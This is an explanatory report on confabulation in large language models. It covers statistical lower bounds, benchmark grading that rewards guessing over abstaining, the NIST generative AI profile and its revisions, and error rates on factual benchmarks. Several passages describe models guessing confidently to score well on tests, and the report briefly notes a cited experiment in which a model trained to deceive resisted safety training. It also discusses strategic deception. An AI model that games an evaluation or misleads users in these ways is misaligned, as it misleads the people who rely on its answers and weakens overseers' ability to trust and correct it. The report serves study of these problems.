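# Confabulation in large language models: how the risk differs between everyday chat and high-stakes use, and why its downstream impact is hard to estimate

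## What is confabulation, and why do language models do it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it replied with just a date each time (3 July, 15 June and 1 January) and did not indicate that it was guessing. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

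Confabulation, which most people call hallucination, is false or erroneous content that a language model presents with confidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the term official standing by listing it among twelve risks in the voluntary generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024).

NIST's definition covers three different failures. A model can make a false claim about the world, as with the birthday. It can depart from material the user supplied, for instance by summarising a patient's record and adding a drug that the record does not contain. It can also contradict itself, for instance by giving two different dates for the same event in one answer. The distinction matters mostly because each kind of failure is checked differently. Anyone who has the patient's record can compare the summary with it, and for that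 reason Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur. A reader can spot a self-contradiction without any source, but spotting it does not show which statement is true. A false claim about the world can look correct, and only outside evidence will expose it.

### The dispute over words

None of the available terms is neutral. In medicine, hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, but a language model perceives nothing. Kalai and colleagues use the word but concede that hallucination in models differs fundamentally from the human experience. "Fabrication" suggests deliberate invention. According to NIST, some commenters complained that both words attribute human characteristics to a machine. NIST chose "confabulation", which in neurology describes how patients with damaged memory fill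 the gaps with invented recollections and believe them. The term implies no intention to deceive, but it still describes something that happens to people, so it does not really escape the complaint. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader granted that people confabulate too, though not quite this much, and thought "shameless guesses" was a better term in that respect.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, prefer the word "bullshit". Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post about their 2024 article of the same name, explains the term using Harry Frankfurt's definition. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter need do neither but hides his lack of concern for truth. The philosophers argue that a program built to produce truthful-looking text, without any concern for truth,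 fits this definition. How well it fits is open to doubt, because a bullshitter hides something on purpose, and *Correction*, a published note to the article (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), keeps their admission that they are not confident chatbots have intentions at all. The word is also impractical for counting errors, since bullshit need not be false and the term therefore covers a chatbot's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

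Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford, who published a detection method in Nature in 2024, use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does. The group's own post about the work, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), argues that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every kind of error, though there is no reason to expect all of them to share one mechanism. The group reserves "confabulation" for errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. Gradient Flow's *Pinpointing Arbitrary Claims with Semantic Entropy* explains that a model asked the same medical question twice may give different answers only because the random seed changed. The Oxford method samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary.

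The three birthdays the model gave for Kalai are confabulations in this sense. If the model had learned one wrong date from a web page and repeated it every time, that would not be a confabulation in this sense, and the method would not detect it. NIST's definition includes both kinds of error. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

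### Next-word prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one of them, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the draw produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

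P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

When a language model continues the phrase "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it assigns nearly all of the probability to dates, because similar phrases in its training text are nearly always followed by one. If his birthday was not in that text, the probability is spread over many dates and none stands out. The model still samples one of them, so the result is grammatical and specific, but sampling again would probably produce a different date.

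The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters until it assigns high probability to the text of a very large corpus. (Formally, they minimise the average of −log P over that text.) This objective does not depend on whether the text is true. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a good predictor of text must give them a fair probability, even though nearly all of them would be false if a model made them up.

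Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulation comes from fitting the distribution of language at all. Another explanation is that a model generating one word at a time can begin a sentence it has no accurate way to finish. They reject this as a statistical explanation, because any probability distribution over documents can be written as the product above, and human speakers also produce one word at a time.

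### The lower bound for facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala formalized the tension in a theorem about base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule or pattern would let anyone work out, such as what a stranger had for lunch or the day she was born. It is informative only for models that are at least roughly calibrated.

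A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gave a 30 percent chance. In the theorem, which applies this idea to generated text, the statements that a calibrated model produces with a given probability appear in real language with that same frequency, on average. Calibration here describes the model's internal probabilities, not any confidence it expresses in words. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could improve its training score just by rescaling them.

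The argument starts from a device of Alan Turing's, which I. J. Good published in 1953, for estimating what a sample has missed. Take one birthday mention at random out of the training text. The chance that the same birthday appears nowhere else in the text is simply the share of mentions that are one-offs. So if one mention in five is a one-off, about one in five of the mentions still to come will concern somebody new. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for birthdays it has not seen. But nothing in its training separates the true unseen birthdays from the false ones, and for each person there are 364 false dates to one true one. Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore lands on falsehoods. In symbols,

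rate of false statements ≥ M − C − 300 × (F/H) − 7/√n

where M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, C is the model's miscalibration, F/H is the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, provided that all the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

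For birthdays this version is actually too loose to be of any use: 300/364 is 0.82, which swallows everything else. It suits facts that have vastly more ways of being false, like the sandwich. The 2025 paper tightened the bound, and also added questions and "I don't know" replies to the setting:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, E is the number of wrong answers available for each question, and δ is again miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model trains on 100 million birthday examples, of which 20 million are such one-offs. The bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, so the model gets at least about 18 percent of answers wrong, whatever its architecture and even if the training text contains no mistakes. A companion result shows that some calibrated model errs on no more than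 about 20 percent, so the lowest achievable error rate is close to the share of one-offs. A model can learn Einstein's birthday reliably because it appears many times in the training text.

Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the formula experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and warn against reading it as an equation, because the weights on one-off facts and on miscalibration varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The formula also assumes that unseen facts have equal probabilities on average. *Innovation* (2026), which derives further lower bounds, points out that without this assumption the original bound depends on the size of the corpus and becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the pool of unseen statements.

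Birthdays are one case of a wider result in the 2025 paper. Any language model can be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of misclassification on a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. For unseen birthdays, the classification is close to chance, so the generated answers are nearly all wrong. Models seldom misspell words, because spelling has a pattern that they learn. Counting letters also has a pattern, but these models are poorly suited to it. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the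 word letter by letter and found the one D.

The bound does not cover every kind of error. Arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for models to get it wrong. The bound also excludes facts that recur in the training text, including references to most books and articles, because authors and publishers advertise them. Invented references must therefore have another cause, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity. The 2025 analysis does cover models that abstain or search. But the bound subtracts miscalibration, so it guarantees errors only in models that are roughly calibrated, and a model that is not calibrated can err far less.

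A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never confabulate if it replied "I don't know" to everything it did not cover. It would also fail to match the distribution of real text, so it would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense. Chatbots have moved some way in that direction through post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers reward a model for following instructions and avoiding falsehoods. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration before post-training and worse calibration after it. The 2023 paper states that hallucination is not inevitable, although its title is easy to misread as saying that it is.

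Retrieval means giving a model documents found by search so that it can base its answer on them. The model then relies less on memory and more on reading, and it confabulates less. When the search finds nothing useful, however, the model goes back to guessing. Even with documents, its confidence can still be a poor guide to its accuracy. In the retrieval system that *CalibraRL* (2026) examined, confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers had a confidence above 80 percent.

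### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulation persists because of how models are tested. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model whose best answer has a probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero, even at 1 in 365. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so each of these choices favours models that guess over models that admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave even partial credit for "I don't know", and its instructions may well rank such a reply below a fair answer that contains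 factual errors.

In their *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. The researchers then told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and moved slightly ahead, with 21.8 percent right against o4-mini's 20.2 percent, but its error rate rose to 76.7 percent. The two models could answer about the same number of questions but differed in how readily they guessed.

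This is good evidence that grading can hide a more cautious model's advantage, but weaker evidence of how much confabulation in current models comes from the incentive and how much from lack of knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the analysis names both causes but doesn't separate them empirically. The paper tries to do so with an experiment that compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer.

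### A scoring rule with a stated threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for mistakes and to announce the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect, from answering,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. When both sides are expanded, the pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

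| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer that is 90% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −9 |

The answer in the last column is the same in every row, with the same one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Only the harm from a mistake changes. The rule also works in reverse, so someone who judges that a mistake does L times as much harm as a right answer does good should want a threshold of L/(1 + L). For a quiz question L might be 1, and answers that are wrong four times in ten are still worth having. For the dose of a dangerous drug even 99 might be too low. The Nature version makes the same contrast with invented acronyms and invented capacity limits for elevators. Whether a 10 percent error rate is tolerable therefore depends on L, which is hard to determine. Ideally the penalty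 would reflect likely harm, but Kalai and colleagues call that impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the people using it.

A penalty of just a tenth of a point per mistake is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini on the SimpleQA figures above. In February 2026 the researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with penalties stated in the question, and tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49 to 36 percent. A developer trying to maximize accuracy would therefore have dropped the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty, the safeguard improved all four scores. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which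 is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

Much of the work since then has tested whether models can follow such a rule, with mixed results. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used prompts that told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated level. With a prompt used for GPT-4o, the smaller Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. Rewording the prompt helped, and 13 of 20 paraphrases produced abstention rates above 80 percent at a threshold of 100 percent. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models directly on stated thresholds, after an earlier attempt by another group failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

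The rule gives a model a reason to abstain when p is low, but it does not ensure that the model estimates p correctly, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes of an equivalent rule. Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many right answers to avoid wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, in which confidence scores were almost perfectly calibrated but overlapped heavily between right and wrong answers. In that simulation, reducing wrong answers from 25 percent of the total to 5 percent means withholding more than half of the right ones.

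Users may not accept more "I don't know" answers in exchange for fewer errors. InfoQ (2025) quotes a Hacker News reader who noticed that the improved error rate of a small GPT-5 model implied "I don't know" on more than half of the questions, and who thought nobody would use such a model. The test used deliberately hard trivia, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds, but the objection has some force for everyday products. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Someone who asks about the safe dose of a painkiller does not usually say whether it is for a short story or for a child with a fever, and a model that answers both in the same way in effect applies the same threshold t to both.

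## What does the NIST profile say about confabulation and the deception of people?

NIST wrote its generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, for readers whose stakes differ just as widely. The profile applies across sectors, so a hospital that wants automatic patient summaries, a bank with a customer chatbot and a company buying a model from a supplier all get the same text. NIST published it in July 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a general method for identifying and handling the risks of AI systems. Both are voluntary. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST produce such a companion. NIST released a draft in April 2024, and a notice in the Federal Register (2024) gave the public until 2 June to comment.

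The twelve risks in the profile range from help with chemical and biological weapons to the environmental impact of training models. The profile describes confabulation in about a page. A reader has to combine that page with two other entries and some 35 pages of tables to see what NIST thinks an organisation should do about confabulation.

### Cause, settings and the patient summary

NIST calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". It attributes them to next-token prediction, which is a short version of the pretraining argument in the previous section, and cites Kalai and Vempala's paper on calibrated models. It does not mention grading that rewards guessing, which Kalai and colleagues described a year later, or discuss abstention under uncertainty. Its closest suggestion is that organisations write criteria for the kinds of queries an application should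 refuse, but these concern the subject of the question rather than the model's confidence in its answer.

The profile says confabulation is particularly relevant in two settings. The first is open-ended prompts that call for long answers. NIST does not explain why, but one reason is that longer answers contain more claims that could be false. If each claim independently has a 1 percent chance of being false, an answer with 40 claims has about a 33 percent chance of containing at least one error. The second setting is any domain that requires expertise or a lot of context. Specialised facts tend to be rarer in training text, and fewer readers can spot mistakes about them. A footnote adds that false content is mostly a problem for text, since people who ask for images, audio or video often want something invented.

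According to NIST, confabulation can cause harm when a user believes false content, often because the response sounds confident, and then acts on it or passes it on. Its example is a confabulated summary of a patient's reports, which could lead a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis or choose the wrong treatment. The example is hypothetical, and the profile includes no actual case and no estimate of how often this might happen. It is still a good example, because doctors use summaries to avoid reading the original record, where they could catch the error.

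### Deception without a deceiver

The profile's short definition of confabulation ends with the words "by which users may be misled or deceived". A confident tone can mislead users. NIST also warns of "confabulated logic or citations" that appear to justify an answer and so lead people to trust it more than they should. For instance, a model may set out logical steps towards a wrong answer. An invented citation is both a false statement and false evidence for another statement. A reader who takes references as a sign that somebody has checked the facts will be less careful about a claim that needs checking.

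In the last example, a language model could falsely assert that it is human or has human traits, and the user might believe it. Unlike the earlier examples, this falsehood is about the model itself, and it could affect how the user interprets the rest of the conversation. NIST also addresses this concern under a separate risk, human-AI configuration, which covers people who inappropriately attribute human qualities to these systems. One suggested action there is to keep a record of human images and mentions of human feelings in a product's interface.

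In all of these examples, deception is an effect on the user. NIST does not attribute any aim to the model, so a wrong date produced by a random draw can deceive someone in this sense, just as a calculated lie can. This usage fits the complaint, recorded in a footnote to the profile, that "hallucination" is too human a word. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* uses a similarly loose sense, counting any false, inaccurate or misleading output as "banal" deceptive behaviour, a term it takes from the scholar Simone Natale. In its survey of 220 people, the most common types respondents had encountered were oversimplified and outdated information. Neither is necessarily a confabulation, and respondents could report only what they had noticed.

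The loose sense is practical because an organisation can study whether its customers end up with false beliefs without first settling whether a language model can intend anything. Its drawback is that the remedies for an honest-looking mistake, such as better sources, more abstention or a second reader, may do nothing about strategic deception, in which a system misleads people in pursuit of some goal. NIST's text on confabulation gives organisations no way to tell the two apart.

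### Two admissions

At the end of its description of confabulation, NIST says that how far language models can deceive people, how they may do so and the risks from adversarial prompting are "emerging areas of study". Experiments on how people are misled have multiplied since the profile was published. NIST adds that the wide range of generative AI's downstream impacts makes it "difficult to estimate the downstream scale and impact of confabulations".

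NIST's admission that the downstream impact of confabulation is hard to estimate is more serious than its mild wording suggests, because NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A laboratory can estimate how likely a model is to produce a false sentence, but the consequences of that sentence are hard to estimate. If the event is a wrong treatment, both the likelihood and the consequences are uncertain. NIST therefore lists confabulation as a risk but cannot say how large it is, either absolutely or compared with the other eleven risks in the profile.

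The reason NIST gives, the variety of impacts, is rather weak by itself, but the profile gives others elsewhere. The opening pages cite the wide range of users, inputs and outputs, the lack of visibility into training data and the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement". An appendix on testing explains that laboratory results may not match ordinary use, because most tests rely on benchmark datasets, while real users phrase their questions in many different ways and models are sensitive to phrasing. NIST concludes that current methods cannot precisely estimate effects that build up over time or across society. It adds in a footnote that any claim of harm also presumes a baseline.

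When NIST wrote the profile, no formal channel existed for reporting AI incidents. Several public databases collected them, but each had its own criteria for inclusion, and some were based on the amount of media coverage. Those databases are more likely to include a lawyer who files invented cases, which may well make the news, than a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug after reading a bad summary, since the doctor may never learn that the summary was at fault.

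### From a false sentence to a false belief, and onwards

NIST covers the middle of the chain, where someone believes the output, in its entry on human-AI configuration. Some experts are needlessly averse to AI systems and lose the benefit of them, while others rely on them too much or judge their output to be better than it is. NIST calls this second error automation bias, meaning excessive deference to automated systems, and writes that it can worsen the risk of confabulation.

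NIST attributes overreliance partly to the "increasing reliability" of the technology, which means that a falling error rate does not guarantee less harm. In an invented example (the profile gives no figures), a model makes an error in 10 percent of its summaries and a doctor catches four errors out of five, so 2 percent of the summaries mislead her. If a better model halves the error rate but she relaxes and catches only three errors out of five, 2 percent still mislead her.

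The NIST profile covers the spread of confabulated falsehoods by people under information integrity. NIST distinguishes misinformation, which people produce or spread without meaning to mislead, from disinformation, which they spread with explicit intent to deceive or cause harm. Generative AI can make both easier to produce or spread, and NIST singles out confabulation as a source of misinformation. The profile takes its standard for good information from a 2022 White House document. Such information separates fact from fiction and inference, acknowledges uncertainty and is open about how far anyone has vetted it. A confidently worded confabulation meets none of these criteria. The only concrete consequence in the entry is a brief fall in the stock market after a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon went viral, from which we can learn little about the effects of chatbots' mistaken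 answers.

The profile's passage on privacy says that a model's inferences about a person can harm her even when they are confabulated, particularly if somebody uses them in a decision about her. The person harmed may never have used the model.

A footnote offers one possible way of sorting the twelve risks. It puts confabulation under technical risks, or malfunctions, but puts human-AI configuration and information integrity under misuse by humans. The term "misuse" fits poorly when a doctor trusts a summary her hospital provided. An organisation that followed this scheme strictly might also have its engineers measure false output while another team studied overreliance, leaving nobody responsible for the number that matters, which is how many false statements people act on. NIST does note that some risks belong to more than one group.

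### The suggested actions

The tables follow the four functions of the parent framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Each action carries tags that link it to one or more of the twelve risks. Of the 212 actions, 18 are tagged for confabulation and about 70 for information integrity. The imbalance is probably because NIST's public working group concentrated on governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents and the provenance of content (records of where a text or image came from), and the actions mainly address these four subjects. Provenance helps a reader find out that a machine wrote a paragraph, but not whether the paragraph is true.

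NIST suggests assessing the accuracy and reliability of output by comparing it with "known ground truth data", using both human and automated methods. This is the most basic check, but NIST tags it under information integrity, not confabulation. The organisation needs a set of questions or documents for which it already has the right answers. Such a set is easy to assemble for a bank's opening hours but takes more work for patient summaries, because clinicians would have to read the records and agree on what a correct summary contains.

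The plainest action that does carry the tag is to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during use. In practice, someone has to check that each cited work exists and then that it supports the claim attached to it. The second step takes longer, and software that only looks up titles would miss a real article cited for a claim it doesn't support.

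Another suggested action is to avoid extrapolating a system's performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". According to the appendix, a model's success in a video game or a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that it is valid or reliable in that domain. A high score on a medical exam therefore does not show that a model can summarise a hospital's records. A related action is to gather evidence that each metric measures the concept it is meant to measure. A score on trivia questions, for example, may measure recall well but faithfulness to a document poorly. NIST also suggests observing systems in real-world scenarios to find problems that controlled tests miss.

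NIST says an organisation should set minimum performance thresholds before it approves a release, and should retrain or withdraw models that fall outside its limits. After release, it should monitor for confabulation and keep records of reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts. NIST does not propose a threshold for any use, and a single number would make little sense in a text for every sector. But this leaves the organisation to make the hardest judgement, how much harm a mistake does relative to the good a right answer does, and it may have a commercial interest in being lenient. A log of reported errors will not settle that judgement, because it omits every error that nobody noticed and cannot give an error rate without a count of all the outputs.

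NIST suggests documenting risks that cannot be measured and explaining why. This at least prevents readers from mistaking a missing measurement for a finding of no risk.

### What changed between April and July 2024

NIST withdrew the April draft when it published the final text, but keeps it online for historical purposes. The two versions differ on several points relevant to confabulation.

| Subject | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
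|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Not an inherent flaw" of language models, but a result of pretraining on next-word prediction | "A natural result" of the design of generative models |
| Frequency | Research indicates that confabulated content is "abundant" | No general statement; a footnote calls legal confabulations pervasive |
| Deception | Part of human-AI configuration, and includes deceptive behaviour by AI systems | Part of confabulation, and concerns what users come to believe |
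| Automation bias | No stated link to confabulation | Can exacerbate the risk of confabulation |
| Comparison with ground truth | Covers the provenance of content | Covers the output itself |
| Prevalence of erroneous output | An action to measure it through field tests or randomised experiments | No such action |

The stated cause changed less than the wording suggests, because both versions attribute confabulation to next-word prediction. The draft attributed the problem to the model's training rather than to the model itself, but that distinction is not very convincing, since a model's behaviour is largely a product of its training.

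The treatment of deception changed more. The draft cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs and standard safety techniques failed to correct it. It described deceptive capabilities as an emergent field of risks and warned that adversaries could prompt such behaviour. It also listed reducing the risk of deception by AI systems among the tasks for which organisations might adjust staff roles. The final text keeps only the remark about adversarial prompting "of such behavior", which now follows a sentence about a model that claims to be human. The phrase is hard to interpret there and is probably left over from the older discussion. The change made the entry on confabulation clearer, but it left the profile with almost nothing on systems that mislead strategically.

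NIST also noticeably softened its advice on disclosure, even though the risk includes people mistaking a machine for a person. In the draft, NIST told organisations to disclose the use of generative AI to end users. In the final version, it asks them to consider doing so in relevant contexts, weighing the likelihood and size of the risk.

The removal of the action on prevalence matters most for estimating impact. The draft asked organisations to "measure, monitor, and document prevalence of erroneous GAI output content", and a separate action asked them to document how often harms occurred and how severe they were, both to the organisation and to outsiders. Together these would have produced some of the data that NIST regrets not having. Neither action is in the final tables. NIST may have cut them just to shorten the tables, which went from about 52 pages to 35. Yet the final version still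 suggests measuring the prevalence of denigrating content by sampling a fraction of real traffic and having people label it. The same procedure would work for false content, although labellers would need more knowledge to recognise an error such as a wrong dose than to recognise an insult.

### Comments and replies

The reception was mostly favorable. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2024) strongly supported NIST's open, consensus-driven process for developing the profile. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tech Policy Press in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) that the drafts were not meant to be comprehensive or to solve problems. She saw their value in providing a shared vocabulary and set of concepts. By that standard, the entry on confabulation does reasonably well, since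 it gives engineers, doctors and lawyers a single definition to discuss.

The objections concerned the list of risks more than the account of confabulation. In *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commended the effort but asked for a separate category for misalignment, meaning cases in which a system's objectives, actions or behaviour depart from human values, intentions or expectations. That category would have covered strategic deception. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) wanted nearly the opposite, asking NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the general AI risks already in the parent framework, with attention to who suffers harm and how. EPIC's approach has some appeal for confabulation, because the effect of a false statement depends on who relies on it, such as a patient or someone settling a bet.

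NIST (2024) posted the comments it received, including those from Amazon, the American Bankers Association and the AI safety group Apollo Research. It does not appear to have published a reply, so its reasoning can only be inferred from the revised text. The list of risks still has twelve entries, and misalignment is not among them. NIST deleted the draft's references to misaligned goals and added a statement that the profile covers risks with an existing evidence base and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That statement may have been its answer to MIRI, but it does not explain why NIST also deleted the mention of the experiment with the deceptive model, since researchers had already carried out that experiment.

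### The revision of the parent framework

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. According to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 the notice still described a revised version as in progress, and none had appeared. The profile remains available, and NIST's web page for the framework still listed it in June 2026.

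ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, NIST AI 200-2, that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations for their own purposes instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. The method suits confabulation because a hospital and a bank need to look for different errors, but results from tailored tests may be harder to compare or to combine into an estimate for a whole sector.

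NIST reports that the instruction about misinformation applies to the parent framework and not to the profile. If NIST extended it to the profile, the entry on confabulation could stay as written, because it describes false content without using the word "misinformation". The entry on information integrity would have to change, and it is the one that explains how a false answer given to one user leads other people to believe something false.

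## How often do models confabulate in everyday chat and search?

How many false answers people get from a chatbot depends partly on what they ask it. In June 2025, 29 percent of ChatGPT messages asked for practical guidance, 24 percent sought information (up from 14 percent) and 24 percent asked for help with writing (down from 36 percent), according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of a large usage study. Only 4.2 percent concerned computer programming.

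Some of these uses leave more room for confabulation than others. Practical guidance includes tutoring and how-to advice, and seeking information covers people, current events, products and recipes, according to the study's definitions as quoted in National Review. In most such conversations the model has to supply the facts. Writing is safer because in about two-thirds of writing messages, or about 16 percent of all messages, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supplied. They can usually compare the new version with the original to see whether it still means the same thing, except perhaps when translating.

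What people use ChatGPT for varies a good deal between groups. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts writing at 33 percent of conversations and practical guidance at under 15 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for practical guidance in OpenAI's global data. The Australian conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share, so they may not be typical. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where 55 to 64 percent of conversations were personal rather than for work or coursework. Health and wellness was the main personal use in all four countries.

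### Factual questions without search

The clearest figures for current models come from tests of what they know without looking anything up. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. For the original version, *AA-Omniscience*, a language-model agent wrote 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy, so the remaining ones are probably much harder than what most people type into a chatbot.

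Artificial Analysis publishes three scores for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and ignores abstentions. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12 percent. It abstained or was partly right on the remaining 9 percent. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 percent of questions it did not get fully right, or about 57 percent. Both figures accurately describe the same set of answers. The 12 percent is the chance that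 someone who asks one of these questions gets a wrong answer, while the 57 percent is roughly how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it does not know the right one.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, so they answered at most about 4 percent of all the questions wrongly, a third of Fable's figure. But three settings of Fable take the top places for net score, so the Gemini models score no higher than 64 and answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a mistake does. If one of the Gemini models was right on 60 percent of the questions (an invented figure), it was wrong on 1.6 percent. When a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable scores 67 and Gemini about 58. When a mistake does three times as much harm, Gemini scores about 55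 and Fable 43.

A model that can answer few questions correctly can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines the rest. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8 percent, with only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It presumably declines most of the questions.

More knowledgeable models are not always more cautious. When Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, came out, *Behold Mythos!* reported that it ranked first for accuracy on this benchmark but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic found that another of its models, Mythos 5.1, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

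Models have still improved a great deal in a year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the benchmark that November, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Fable 5.2 is now right more than six times as often as it is wrong, on a harder set of questions. Memorising the published questions does not seem to explain the progress. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

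Anthropic has a similar test, a set of difficult questions written by people. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of an Anthropic system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's behaviour and risks), reports that Claude Mythos Preview without search answered 60.1 percent correctly and was unsure on 12.9 percent, which leaves 27 percent wrong. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, got 41 percent right.

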